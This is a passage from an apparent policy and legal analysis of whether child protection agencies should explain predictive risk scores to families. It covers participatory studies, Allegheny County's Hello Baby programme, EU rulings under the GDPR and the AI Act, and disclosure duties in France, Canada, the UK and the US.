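In 2019, Brown and colleagues held workshops with an agency that was developing a predictive model, and asked agency workers and members of the community to respond to scenarios about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently of any agency in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) so that they could ask whether agencies should use these models at all.

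Thirty-five people took part in seven online workshops. Fourteen said an agency had investigated them, 20 had worked in child protection or studied it, and some were in both groups. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were only for parents, so they could speak without agency staff present.

Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought would continue or worsen existing problems in child protection. They proposed using the data instead for tools that would evaluate agencies and their workers, advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or direct help to families before anything went wrong. Some proposed changes that need little or no technology. Participants also suggested limits on the models in case agencies kept using them.

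This group was not typical of all parents under investigation. The researchers recruited many of the parents through an organisation that trains parent advocates, whose members are probably more critical than average. The study also included only one former foster youth and one adoptee. But the opposition is hard to attribute to misunderstanding. The researchers began each workshop with about ten minutes on how the models work, using two diagrams, and surveys before and after found no significant change in participants' opinions.

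Those ten minutes are also relevant to the claim that scores are too complicated for families. Only two participants had much technical knowledge of the models, yet the groups then discussed the models' uses and dangers for an hour. This suggests that an agency could explain the general idea in a short leaflet or conversation, though it doesn't prove that a parent could interpret her own score.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes a study of what parents and social workers consider fair, in which parents used an explanation screen themselves. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants thought aloud while exploring predictions about artificial cases modelled on Allegheny County's data. People may judge a stranger's score more calmly than their own, so agencies would learn more from a similar study in which parents saw their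 own scores.

Parents who don't know that an agency scores them, like those Washington interviewed in New York City, cannot say what they want to know about the score. Agencies can generally learn more from the studies about whether parents accept risk scores than about how to explain one. A mother who thinks the county should not score families at all will get little from a clearer list of reasons for her score. She needs to know who decided to use the model and how to object to that decision.

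### Larimer County's plan

As of 2022, Larimer County was the clearest American exception to the usual practice of withholding scores, because it planned to share them with families. It is unclear whether any family there has received one. The county has continued to work with a predictive model, and the Sibyl study had given the county's designers a tested way to show the reasons for a score. But the county would have had to rewrite those screens for parents, who do not think of their lives as lists of risk and protective factors.

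The designers of a version for families would also have had to decide whose records to show. The Sibyl screens were for workers who could already look up everyone in the household, so they did not need to hide a father's treatment record from the mother.

### Hello Baby and Michael Veale's recommendations

Allegheny County has considered explaining a different score to families. Its Hello Baby programme supports parents of newborns and uses a predictive model to help decide how much support to offer each family. Veale (2019) reviewed the plan under its earlier name in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*. Families who scored 20 would be eligible for the most intensive services, and those who scored 15 to 19 for a lower level. Everyone could use the basic services.

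The county had a serious reason for the programme, because about 65 percent of the children who died in fatal incidents there, mostly babies and toddlers, had never been referred to its human services department. A high score leads to an offer of services that the parents can refuse. Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, asked the county to promise that the score would never start an investigation. The county replied that it would never use the score in child protection screening or investigations.

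The county's Department of Human Services answers each of Veale's 20 recommendations in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Seven recommendations concern what families or the public can find out, or which scores the county keeps.

| Veale's recommendation | The county's response |
|---|---|
| Explain in plain language, on request, why a family was offered targeted services, and tell families that they can ask | It was testing wording with an outside organisation, the Camden Coalition, and would train staff |
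| Let people request all the information about them that went into the score, and tell them so | People could see their own service records online, and a new website would make this easier |
| Replace scores too low for targeted services with "Ineligible" | Service providers would see no scores, and would receive nothing about ineligible families |
| Delete a score when the county has no further planned use for it | It referred to the previous answer |
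| Make any score it keeps for later services as coarse as possible | It would not use scores for later services |
| Publish the model online, if this would not expose private data | A public report would cover this |
| Publish the model's main inputs, logic and performance | The public report, the evaluations and a Pittsburgh task force on algorithms would cover this |

The county agreed in principle with most of these recommendations, but its answers on individual explanations are vague. It did not say whether a mother who asked would learn which records had raised her score. "Communication strategies" could mean a personal explanation or a general paragraph about the programme.

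The county's answer on input data also falls short of what Veale asked for. A mother can log in to the website and check the records of services she has received, which could reveal a mistake. But the county does not say that the website would show which of those records the model used, what values it took from them, or whether it used other data. Without those values, she would not see an entry such as "earlier reports: 0" that would alert her to a missing record.

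The response is confusing about deletion. It says that scores "will not be shared or retained", but later explains that the county will permanently keep every score in a database for research and checking, which only its analysts can use. Veale had allowed for separate research copies, so this may be a reasonable compromise, but a parent who read only the first statement would think the county had deleted her score.

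Deleting the score would give less protection than it seems to. Veale points out that the model always gives the same result for the same data, so anyone who kept the model and the family's records could easily calculate the score again. This also means that if the county kept dated copies of the model and the records it had used, it could explain a score years later without leaving the number on the family's file.

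The county went furthest on publication, listing the model's variables publicly and offering the weights to anyone who asked. It added that even experienced data scientists could not interpret the variables and their weights, because the model predicts outcomes without identifying their causes. The county is right that the weights do not show why a family is struggling, but they do show exactly how the model treated the family's records. If a mother asked, the county could use the weights to calculate how much each record contributed to the score.

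Veale had doubts about personal explanations too. They leave people to work out whether a decision about them was wrong, and here those people have just given birth and may be struggling in other ways. The explanations can also be least helpful to people with unusual records, who may want them most. Veale therefore thought it more promising to give researchers, journalists and civil society groups access to the model, if necessary on secure computers that the county controls.

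The county needs outside experts to check for faults that affect thousands of families, which no individual mother could find. It also needs mothers to check their own files, because only someone with access to a mother's file, and usually only the mother herself, would notice that it contains another woman's jail booking.

Unlike the county's hotline tool, Hello Baby gives families notice and a way to opt out. Hospital staff hand parents a leaflet about the programme that explains how to opt out, and the county then sends them the information by post. Parents can opt out before the county scores them or refuse the services afterwards, and the county says that neither choice will affect a child protection case.

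Even when a score is withheld, Veale noted, anyone who knows the rules can work out a family's minimum score from the services it receives. An investigator who learned that a mother was in the most intensive programme could infer that she had scored 20. The county answered that hospitals, doctors and community groups would also be able to refer families, so taking part would not prove that a family had a high score. This protects families only if enough of them join through those referrals.

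### Who would deliver the explanation

In Allegheny County and New York City, parents are most likely to ask their caseworker about a score, but the caseworker cannot see it. A screening supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers had complained about having to investigate reports that looked minor, and that it was hard to justify the decisions to investigate to people who could not see the score. Supervisors will not find it easier to explain those decisions to families.

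If a letter told the mother during the investigation that her household had scored 17, she would probably mention it at the next visit, and the caseworker would also learn the score the agency is withholding. The simplest solution is to send the letter after the caseworker has recorded a finding. Until then, the caseworker could, without knowing any family's score, give every family the same card, which would say that the agency uses risk scores and whom to contact about them.

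#### A separate officer

The contact could be an officer who works apart from the screeners and investigators. The officer would need to know how much each factor contributed to the family's score and which values from the records the model used, and would need the authority to correct an error and recalculate the score. Screeners could not do this job without more training, since they misjudged how some facts affected the score.

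The officer would also need the reasons for the decision to investigate, which may be hard to find. In Allegheny County, staff must write down their reasons when they override the high-risk label, but Kawakami and colleagues describe no such rule for accepting it. The files may therefore contain the least reasoning about the families whom the county investigated because of the label. Requiring a short written reason for every investigation would fix this, but it would add work for an office that has sometimes been short-staffed.

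An officer employed by the agency has a conflict of interest, because the agency may later face the same parent in court. The officer could also be legally required to report new suspicions, so a mother might hesitate to correct an old record by saying she was in a different clinic at the time. An independent office, such as an ombudsman, would reduce the conflict, but it would need access to the agency's data and might have very few cases in a small county.

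#### An advocate

Many of the parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops now work as advocates for other parents. An advocate who has been through an investigation can explain what the letter means, help a mother check it against her own memory, and go with her to a meeting with the officer. The mother might also believe an advocate who told her that a score of 17 was not a finding of neglect, even if she would not believe the agency.

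Advocates usually cannot see the agency's records, and the agency could not show them the father's without his permission. They would have to rely on the officer's letter, so they would be better at helping a parent respond to an explanation than at producing one. They would also need training, since the Allegheny interviews show that people who work with a score every day can easily misunderstand it.

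#### A lawyer

A lawyer can keep what the mother says confidential and can use an error in the score to challenge the agency. A court could also let the lawyer see the full contributions to the score in confidence, including the father's records. The secure computers that Veale suggested for journalists would also suit lawyers and their experts.

The main drawback of relying on lawyers is that many parents don't have one until the agency goes to court, and most investigations never get that far. Lawyers also often don't know there is a score to ask for. The agency could solve the second problem by having the officer send the parent's lawyer a copy of the letter as soon as the agency files a case. But a mother whose investigation closes after two visits would still depend on the officer and, if there is one nearby, an advocate for an explanation.

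## European rights to an explanation

In the United States, a parent who wants to see her risk score must usually persuade a court that the government has deprived her of something, whereas a parent in the European Union (EU) can begin by writing to the agency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people see the information that organisations hold about them, including child protection agencies and companies. It also entitles some people to an explanation of how a computer used that information. The leading cases concern credit scores and welfare fraud, so how courts would apply them to a family under investigation is partly guesswork.

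### What a person can ask for

Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data and, if so, get a copy. They don't have to give a reason or show harm.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information about "automated decision-making, including profiling". Profiling means using a computer to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or behaviour, so it includes risk scoring. The organisation must disclose the automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe its significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

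These additional rights are certain only for the decisions that Article 22 covers. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least in those cases". A parent could argue that "at least" means an agency should explain other uses of a score too, but the wording doesn't require it to.

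An organisation can make a fully automated decision about someone if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A child protection agency would realistically need a law, because it has no contract with the parents and a mother who fears losing her child can hardly consent freely. That law must include suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) also restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records. If the agency's score counted as an automated decision, the agency could use the father's drug treatment record only with his explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

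Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, goes further than the articles. It mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and says that a fully automated measure "should not concern a child". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create rules, and Article 22 does not mention children. The recital still poses a problem for an agency whose model scores children.

A 2023 judgment weakened the argument most agencies would make, that Article 22 does not apply because a member of staff makes every decision. New York City's agency says that staff make every decision when it uses its own model.

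### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held about her and for the erasure of some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

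The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that only the first condition was really in doubt. A computer produces the scores, and a refusal of credit is a standard example of a significant effect.

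The CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. It relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on SCHUFA's scores, since banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. SCHUFA therefore made an automated decision about OQ when it produced her score, even though another company turned her down.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, because it had not made a decision. The bank could not explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. A parent in New York City has much the same problem when she asks her caseworker about a flag.

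The CJEU's judgment also treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so scoring that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. A national law that authorises such scoring must require sound statistical methods and steps to correct errors and prevent discrimination. It must also give people at least the right to have a person intervene, to put their own view and to challenge the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring met these conditions.

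An agency that runs its own model could argue that the judgment doesn't apply to it. The CJEU emphasised that the case involved three parties, and a single agency holds both the score and the method, so there is less of a gap in legal protection to close. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties. An agency that pays a university or a company to calculate its scores would look a lot like a bank that buys them from SCHUFA.

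It is harder to say how strongly staff must rely on a score for it to count as an automated decision. The CJEU had an easy case, because banks almost always refused people with low scores. It wrote that the score played a "determining role" but did not set a percentage, so an agency whose staff follow a score seven times in ten cannot tell from the judgment whether its score counts.

### What the explanation must contain

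In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had used an automated process to assess her as unable to afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and a court upheld the order in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

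A Vienna court that had to enforce the order appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

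The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires less than this, but much more than the company had given. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. An organisation cannot refuse to explain its method because it is too complicated.

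The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data about CK had been different. This would be a kind of counterfactual explanation.

The judges based the right on its purpose, which is to let people understand the reasons for an automated decision well enough to contest it under Article 22. A letter that gave the seven-year-old's mother the gist of her own case would probably be enough, but a general notice like Idaho's would help her about as little as "equal weighting" helped CK.

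The CJEU does not require organisations to let people recalculate their own scores, as the Houston teachers wanted to do, but it does require them to describe what really happened. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced one result for the phone company and a different one for CK, it would have to explain the difference. CK would still need someone else to check whether the explanation was true. A data protection authority can do this, because the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs from an organisation and binds its staff to secrecy.

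The judgment's short passage on access to data may be its most useful part for a family with a withheld score. The CJEU noted that CK could use the right of access to get the credit profile the company had made for the phone company, because personal data include data that an organisation generates itself. A risk score is data of this kind, so it seems that a parent in the EU could ask for the number even if a person made the decision and the agency owed her no explanation of it. She could also use the copy of her data to check the records behind the score.

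#### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied access that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because an authority or court must weigh both sides' interests in each case.

An organisation that thinks an answer would reveal protected information, including other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Other people's interests can limit the answer but should not lead the organisation to refuse all information.

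This would help the mother whose score is high partly because of the father's treatment record. The agency could not reject her whole request just because his record contributed to the score. It would have to explain the part that concerned her, and the authority could inspect the rest.

It is less clear how this would work in routine cases. Most household scores depend on records about several people, so an agency might have to send almost every request to the authority. The agency would probably answer what it could and involve the authority only if a parent objected, but the judgment does not clearly allow that.

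### A Dutch system that kept its flags secret

Besides the GDPR, the European Convention on Human Rights can also be a basis for a challenge. The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. The system linked files from different public bodies and used risk models to pick out people worth investigating. The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

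Secrecy was a large part of the problem with SyRI. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, a summary by a network of human rights groups, reports that the government kept the risk models and data secret and did not individually notify people when it entered their data. The court found the legislation neither transparent nor verifiable, and ruled that the government's aims did not justify such a large intrusion into private life. It ordered the government to stop using the system, according to the American Society of International Law. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had told the court that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest people in particular.

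A SyRI risk report did not take away anyone's benefits, but it could cause officials to investigate the person, so it resembles New York City's flag more than a credit score. The court thought that such a report significantly affected the person's private life, but it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. ESCR-Net's summary goes too far in stating that the GDPR bans profiling, because Article 22 restricts only certain decisions based on profiling.

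A family could use the same argument to challenge the law that authorises a child protection model. If the family won, the agency would have to stop scoring everyone under that law, but the family might still not learn why the agency had flagged it. A court could also reach a different outcome, because the Hague judges weighed privacy against catching fraud, and a government has a stronger interest in preventing serious injuries to children. The Hague ruling also comes from one Dutch trial court, though the convention applies across most of Europe, including in countries outside the EU.

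### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a newer right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision is not fully automated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

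Article 86 of the EU AI Act would suit a parent better than the GDPR in one respect. If a screening team chose to investigate her family ahead of another because her score was 17, the team would have to tell her that the score affected its choice and what else it considered, such as a teacher's account of a hungry child. The GDPR's explanation covers only the automated part of the decision.

The right has three exceptions. It does not cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2). It is subject to any exceptions or restrictions in other EU law, or in national law that complies with EU law. It also applies only if EU law does not already provide the same right, so a parent who could get the explanation under the GDPR would have to use the GDPR.

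#### The date it applies

On the official text, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date that *Article 113* sets, with exceptions, for the Act. Many summaries correctly state that the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but this postponement does not cover Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act shortly before the general starting date, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments neither change nor postpone it.

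An agency could still dispute this, because Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. The agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A parent could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The parent's reading of the dates is plainer, but the agency's argument is not unreasonable.

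Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that has used the same model for years could cite this rule and tell parents to wait until then. If it refits the model to newer cases, as New York City's agency did in 2025, a court might have to decide whether that was a significant change in design.

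#### Whether child protection is on the list

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas. It does not list screening reports of child abuse or neglect, though three entries are fairly close to it.

The nearest entry on the list covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An investigation is not a benefit, and the family has not applied for it. Some officials describe their work as a service to families, as Kroll did when it defended New York City's models. If an agency took this view in court, it would strengthen a parent's argument that the list covers the agency's system.

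A programme like Allegheny County's Hello Baby would fit Article 86 much better, because its score determines which parents qualify for intensive support. Article 86 might therefore let a mother find out why an agency did not offer her a family support worker, but not why it sent an investigator to her home.

The other entries concern the police and the courts. Annex III includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. That entry could apply if the police scored children themselves, but a child protection agency is not normally a law enforcement authority. The entry on justice covers systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, whereas agencies build these models for their own staff.

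Child protection screening therefore probably falls outside Article 86, even though it can matter more to a family than many of the uses listed in Annex III. The EU seems unlikely to change this soon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes. The Commission also published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems that month, and the final version, due by August 2027, might settle how widely to read "services".

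A simple model might also fall outside the Act because the Act applies only to AI systems, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that term exclude some established uses of logistic regression. An agency with a model like Colorado's could argue that this exclusion covers it, though a court might well treat the model as AI because it makes predictions about individual children.

### Two invented agencies

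Suppose two child protection agencies in the EU each run a risk model. At the screening agency, the call screener sees the score before recommending whether to investigate, as in Allegheny County. At the review agency, the software sends the highest-scoring open investigations to senior specialists, who never see the scores, as in New York City. Both agencies withhold the scores from parents.

#### The screening agency

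The mother of the hungry seven-year-old asks the screening agency why it investigated her. An investigation probably affects her significantly enough for Article 22, because an official comes into her home and questions her child. It is much less certain that the decision was automated.

Whether the mother could demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) depends on what the screeners usually do with a score. If they often set it aside, as staff in Allegheny and Douglas counties did, the agency would not be drawing strongly on the score, and she could not demand one. If they accepted nearly every recommendation to investigate, the agency would be like the banks that relied on SCHUFA's scores.

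The agency's screeners might weigh a score of 10 against the rest of the file but almost never override a high-risk label. In that case, only the families with the label would have received an automated decision.

Parents cannot tell how often screeners override the software. The agency has those figures, but parents would need the data protection authority or a court to get them. If the agency had to publish its override rates, parents and their lawyers could judge whether to ask for an explanation.

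#### The review agency

A mother whose case the review agency flagged would find it easier to prove that the selection was automated than that the review significantly affected her. Nobody weighs her score before the software puts her case on the specialists' list, so the selection appears to be based solely on automated processing.

The parent's claim would probably fail if the specialist only checks the file for missing documents. She would have a better case if the review led to phone calls to her child's school, a consultation with the agency's lawyers or more visits. The Hague court's view of SyRI's risk reports would help her, although SyRI led officials to open investigations and this agency had already opened one.

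New York City's agency told its auditors that there would be "no basis for a complaint". That answer would be difficult to defend in the EU, where the right of access applies to the mother's data however the agency uses it, and she doesn't need to show that the flag harmed her.

| What the mother wants | Screening agency | Review agency |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agency's data about her | Yes, within the limits of the law | Yes, within the limits of the law |
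| Her household's score, or the fact that it was flagged | Probably | Probably |
| An explanation under the GDPR | If screeners nearly always follow the score | If the review affects her significantly |
| Notice of the scoring as automated decision-making, without asking | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| An explanation under Article 86 | Probably not, because child protection is not listed | Probably not, for the same reason |
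| A ruling that the law behind the model breaches her right to family life | Possible | Possible, with a stronger argument because even the reviewers don't see the score |

If both mothers won, they would receive different explanations. The screening agency would have to explain the score but, strictly speaking, not the teacher's allegation or the screener's reasoning. The review agency would have to explain how it ranked her case among the others, which records raised its rank and what the review could lead to. National law on administrative decisions might require more in either case.

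### How an agency could refuse

Even a parent with a good claim might not get an answer. The agency could first argue that the score is her child's data, not hers, because models like Allegheny's score each child. Parents usually exercise a young child's rights, but an agency that suspects a mother of neglect could say that she cannot act for her child in a dispute about that neglect. She could reply that the score also concerns her because the model used her own records, such as her jail booking. Her argument seems right for a household score built largely from the parents' histories, but it is weaker for a score that depends mostly on the child's own records. In that case, a court might appoint someone independent to ask on the child's behalf.

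An older child may also have interests of their own. If a fifteen-year-old told a school counsellor something that became part of the record, an explanation could reveal it to the parent the child was talking about. It could also identify relatives and neighbours who made earlier reports. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an agency should look for a way to answer without exposing any of these people. If there is no way to do that, the authority or court could let the agency withhold the part that would expose them.

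The broadest limit is Article 23 of the GDPR, which allows national law to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 to protect other people's rights and freedoms. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of the right. Where relevant, the law must also specify what it restricts and how it prevents abuse, and provide for people to be told about the restriction unless that would defeat its purpose. An agency could therefore have legal grounds to refuse to confirm that a score exists.

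That would be reasonable while an investigation is open, but much less so once the agency has closed the case and found nothing.

A government might prefer to exempt child protection scores altogether. The CJEU's objection to Austria's rule on trade secrets suggests that a permanent exemption would fail, because it would decide every case in advance. But protecting a child matters more than protecting a company's formula, and Article 23 expressly allows restrictions by legislation, so a court might accept a wider rule here than it did for credit scores. Such a rule could block both kinds of request, because Article 86 of the AI Act also gives way to lawful national restrictions.

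A mother who receives a refusal can complain to the data protection authority, which can inspect the records she is not allowed to see. It could confirm that the treatment record in the file really belongs to the father, without telling her about the treatment. This is an advantage over the American position, but the process can be so slow that a child who was seven when the agency made its decision could be a teenager before a parent got an explanation. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled on her case in December 2023. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019 but had received no further explanation when she asked another court to enforce the order, and the CJEU did not answer that court's questions until February 2025.

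## Duties on public agencies to notify, explain and publish

European data protection law gives a right to an explanation mainly when a computer has effectively made the decision, and in practice a parent usually has to ask for it. Other rules put the duty on the agency and apply even when a member of staff decides.

These rules fit child protection scores badly because the score only assists the person who decides, the caseworker who visits may never see it, and the investigation it leads to can end without any formal decision.

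### France: notice on the decision, weights on request

A French agency must disclose an algorithm that helped an official reach a decision about an individual. According to a report on Vie publique, a government information site, this duty comes from a 2016 law that is now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration. The duty applies whether or not the algorithm uses personal data. The agency must state on the decision itself that it used an algorithm, explain the algorithm's purpose, and tell the person how to ask for more information.

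Etalab (2020), the French government's open data team, lists what the agency must supply if the person asks:

- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it used and their sources;
- its parameters and their weights, applied to the person's own case;
- the operations it carried out.

This French rule would give the mother of the hungry seven-year-old more than almost any other. She would learn from the first item whether the score decided the matter or only supplemented the teacher's account. From the second, she could learn that the software had recorded no earlier reports when there had been four. The third comes close to a full list of contributions to the score, such as 0.8 for the reports and 0.5 for her jail booking. She would probably not get the father's treatment record, because French law protects other people's privacy.

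Getting an answer may be hard. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a month's silence counts as a refusal, so the agency can turn her down without replying. She would then have to go to the national commission on access to administrative documents before she could sue. The agency may also withhold information, including the notice itself, if disclosure would endanger someone's safety or hinder the search for offences. A child protection agency could easily invoke either exception.

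In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let agencies take more decisions by algorithm alone. France's constitutional court upheld that part of the law in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but only because of several safeguards:

- If an agency cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
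- A person who appeals must get a new decision that does not rest solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records.
- The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. This rules out software that rewrites its own rules without the agency's approval.

These safeguards protect only people whose decision was fully automated, and the penalty for leaving out the notice has the same limit. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void. When the government proposed this penalty in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10*, it acknowledged that the duty to give notice applied more widely, but said the notice was a substantive guarantee only for fully automated decisions. If a screener had looked at the score, the decision would presumably stand even if the agency never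 mentioned the score. Agencies therefore face fewer restrictions when their staff consult a secret model than when the model decides alone.

The notice requirement in the French code also applies only to individual decisions, and French courts treat many earlier steps as preparatory. If a court treated the opening of a child protection inquiry as preparatory, the agency would have no decision on which to print the notice.

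The nearest French parallel is the national family benefits fund, which has used risk scores to choose which recipients to check. After the July 2020 deadline, Paula Forteza, a member of parliament, asked the government whether the fund was giving the required notices, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Transparence des algorithmes publics*. Her question suggests that the notices were not easy to find.

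### Canada: more explanation for more serious decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments' systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it would cover a score that only assists a decision. The department must give notice before the decision, in plain language and through every channel it uses to deliver the service. Afterwards it must give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision.

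A department's duties depend on the system's impact level, which it determines using a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The levels run from I, for brief and easily reversed effects, to IV, for irreversible ones. In the Directive's original form, a department with a level I system could explain common results on a web page. At level II it had to explain an individual decision on request, and at levels III and IV it had to send the explanation with the decision. At levels II to IV the duty applied only if the department had refused a benefit or service or taken some regulatory action.

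The levels would be hard to apply to a hotline score. A department might choose level II if it considered only the home visit, because visits end and most families leave the system soon afterwards, but it would choose level III or IV if it also considered the removals that sometimes follow. Even then, a decision to investigate does not deny anyone a benefit, and the department could argue that it is not a regulatory action either. The notice requirement would be much easier to meet, because a general statement on the agency's website would probably satisfy the Directive without warning any particular family.

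In practice, the Directive does not apply to child protection, because the provinces run those services. It also leaves out some federal bodies, including the tax agency and the armed forces. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system from before April 2020 comes under the Directive only once a department significantly modifies it. Under such a rule, New York City might not have had to meet any requirements for its 2018 model until it retrained the model in 2025.

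Canada's experience shows that the wording of these duties matters. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments had no clear account of what a "meaningful explanation" was or when they had to publish their impact assessments. Officials then proposed that departments publish each assessment before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board amended the Directive in 2023 to list what an explanation must contain, including the system's role, its output and the main factors behind the decision. A letter with those three items would be close to the gist that English courts require.

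### The United Kingdom: public records and a looser data law

The United Kingdom relies mainly on publication. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must complete a public record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool, but the department doesn't have to notify anyone whose case the tool affected. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to leave out information that could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system. American child protection agencies have given versions of most of these reasons for withholding scores.

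Councils run children's social care in England, and the guidance only encourages them to publish records. No national rule seems to require a council to tell parents about a predictive tool it uses in this work. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a record for a tool that rates the risk of vehicle-testing garages to help inspectors decide which to visit first. A council that ranked families for visits in the same way could choose not to publish a record.

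British data protection law has become more permissive. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on fully automated decisions with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now make a fully automated decision if it tells the person about it, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, which would include the father's treatment record.

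The new rules don't help a parent if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. They would not cover a case in which a screener weighs the score against the allegation, but they might cover one in which a flag sends the case to a reviewer without anyone weighing it. The information regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), and the final version may settle how much a person must do to count as involved.

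A British parent can ask for the data a council holds about her, but UK law lets the council refuse her request for information about a child's abuse if disclosure would not be in the child's best interests.

### The American federal memoranda

The main federal rules on government use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues management instructions to federal agencies. Its March 2024 memorandum covered AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a significant decision about someone. It listed uses that agencies should presume to affect people's rights, including risk assessments about child protective actions. When such a system led to an adverse decision about someone, the agency had to tell them and, where practicable, let them ask a person to reconsider it. OMB strongly encouraged agencies to explain the decision but did not require it.

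OMB replaced this memorandum in April 2025. Like the old one, the new memorandum covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision, which it calls "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but they no longer have a separate duty to notify the person affected. This weakens the appeal, because someone who doesn't know a system was involved is unlikely to challenge it.

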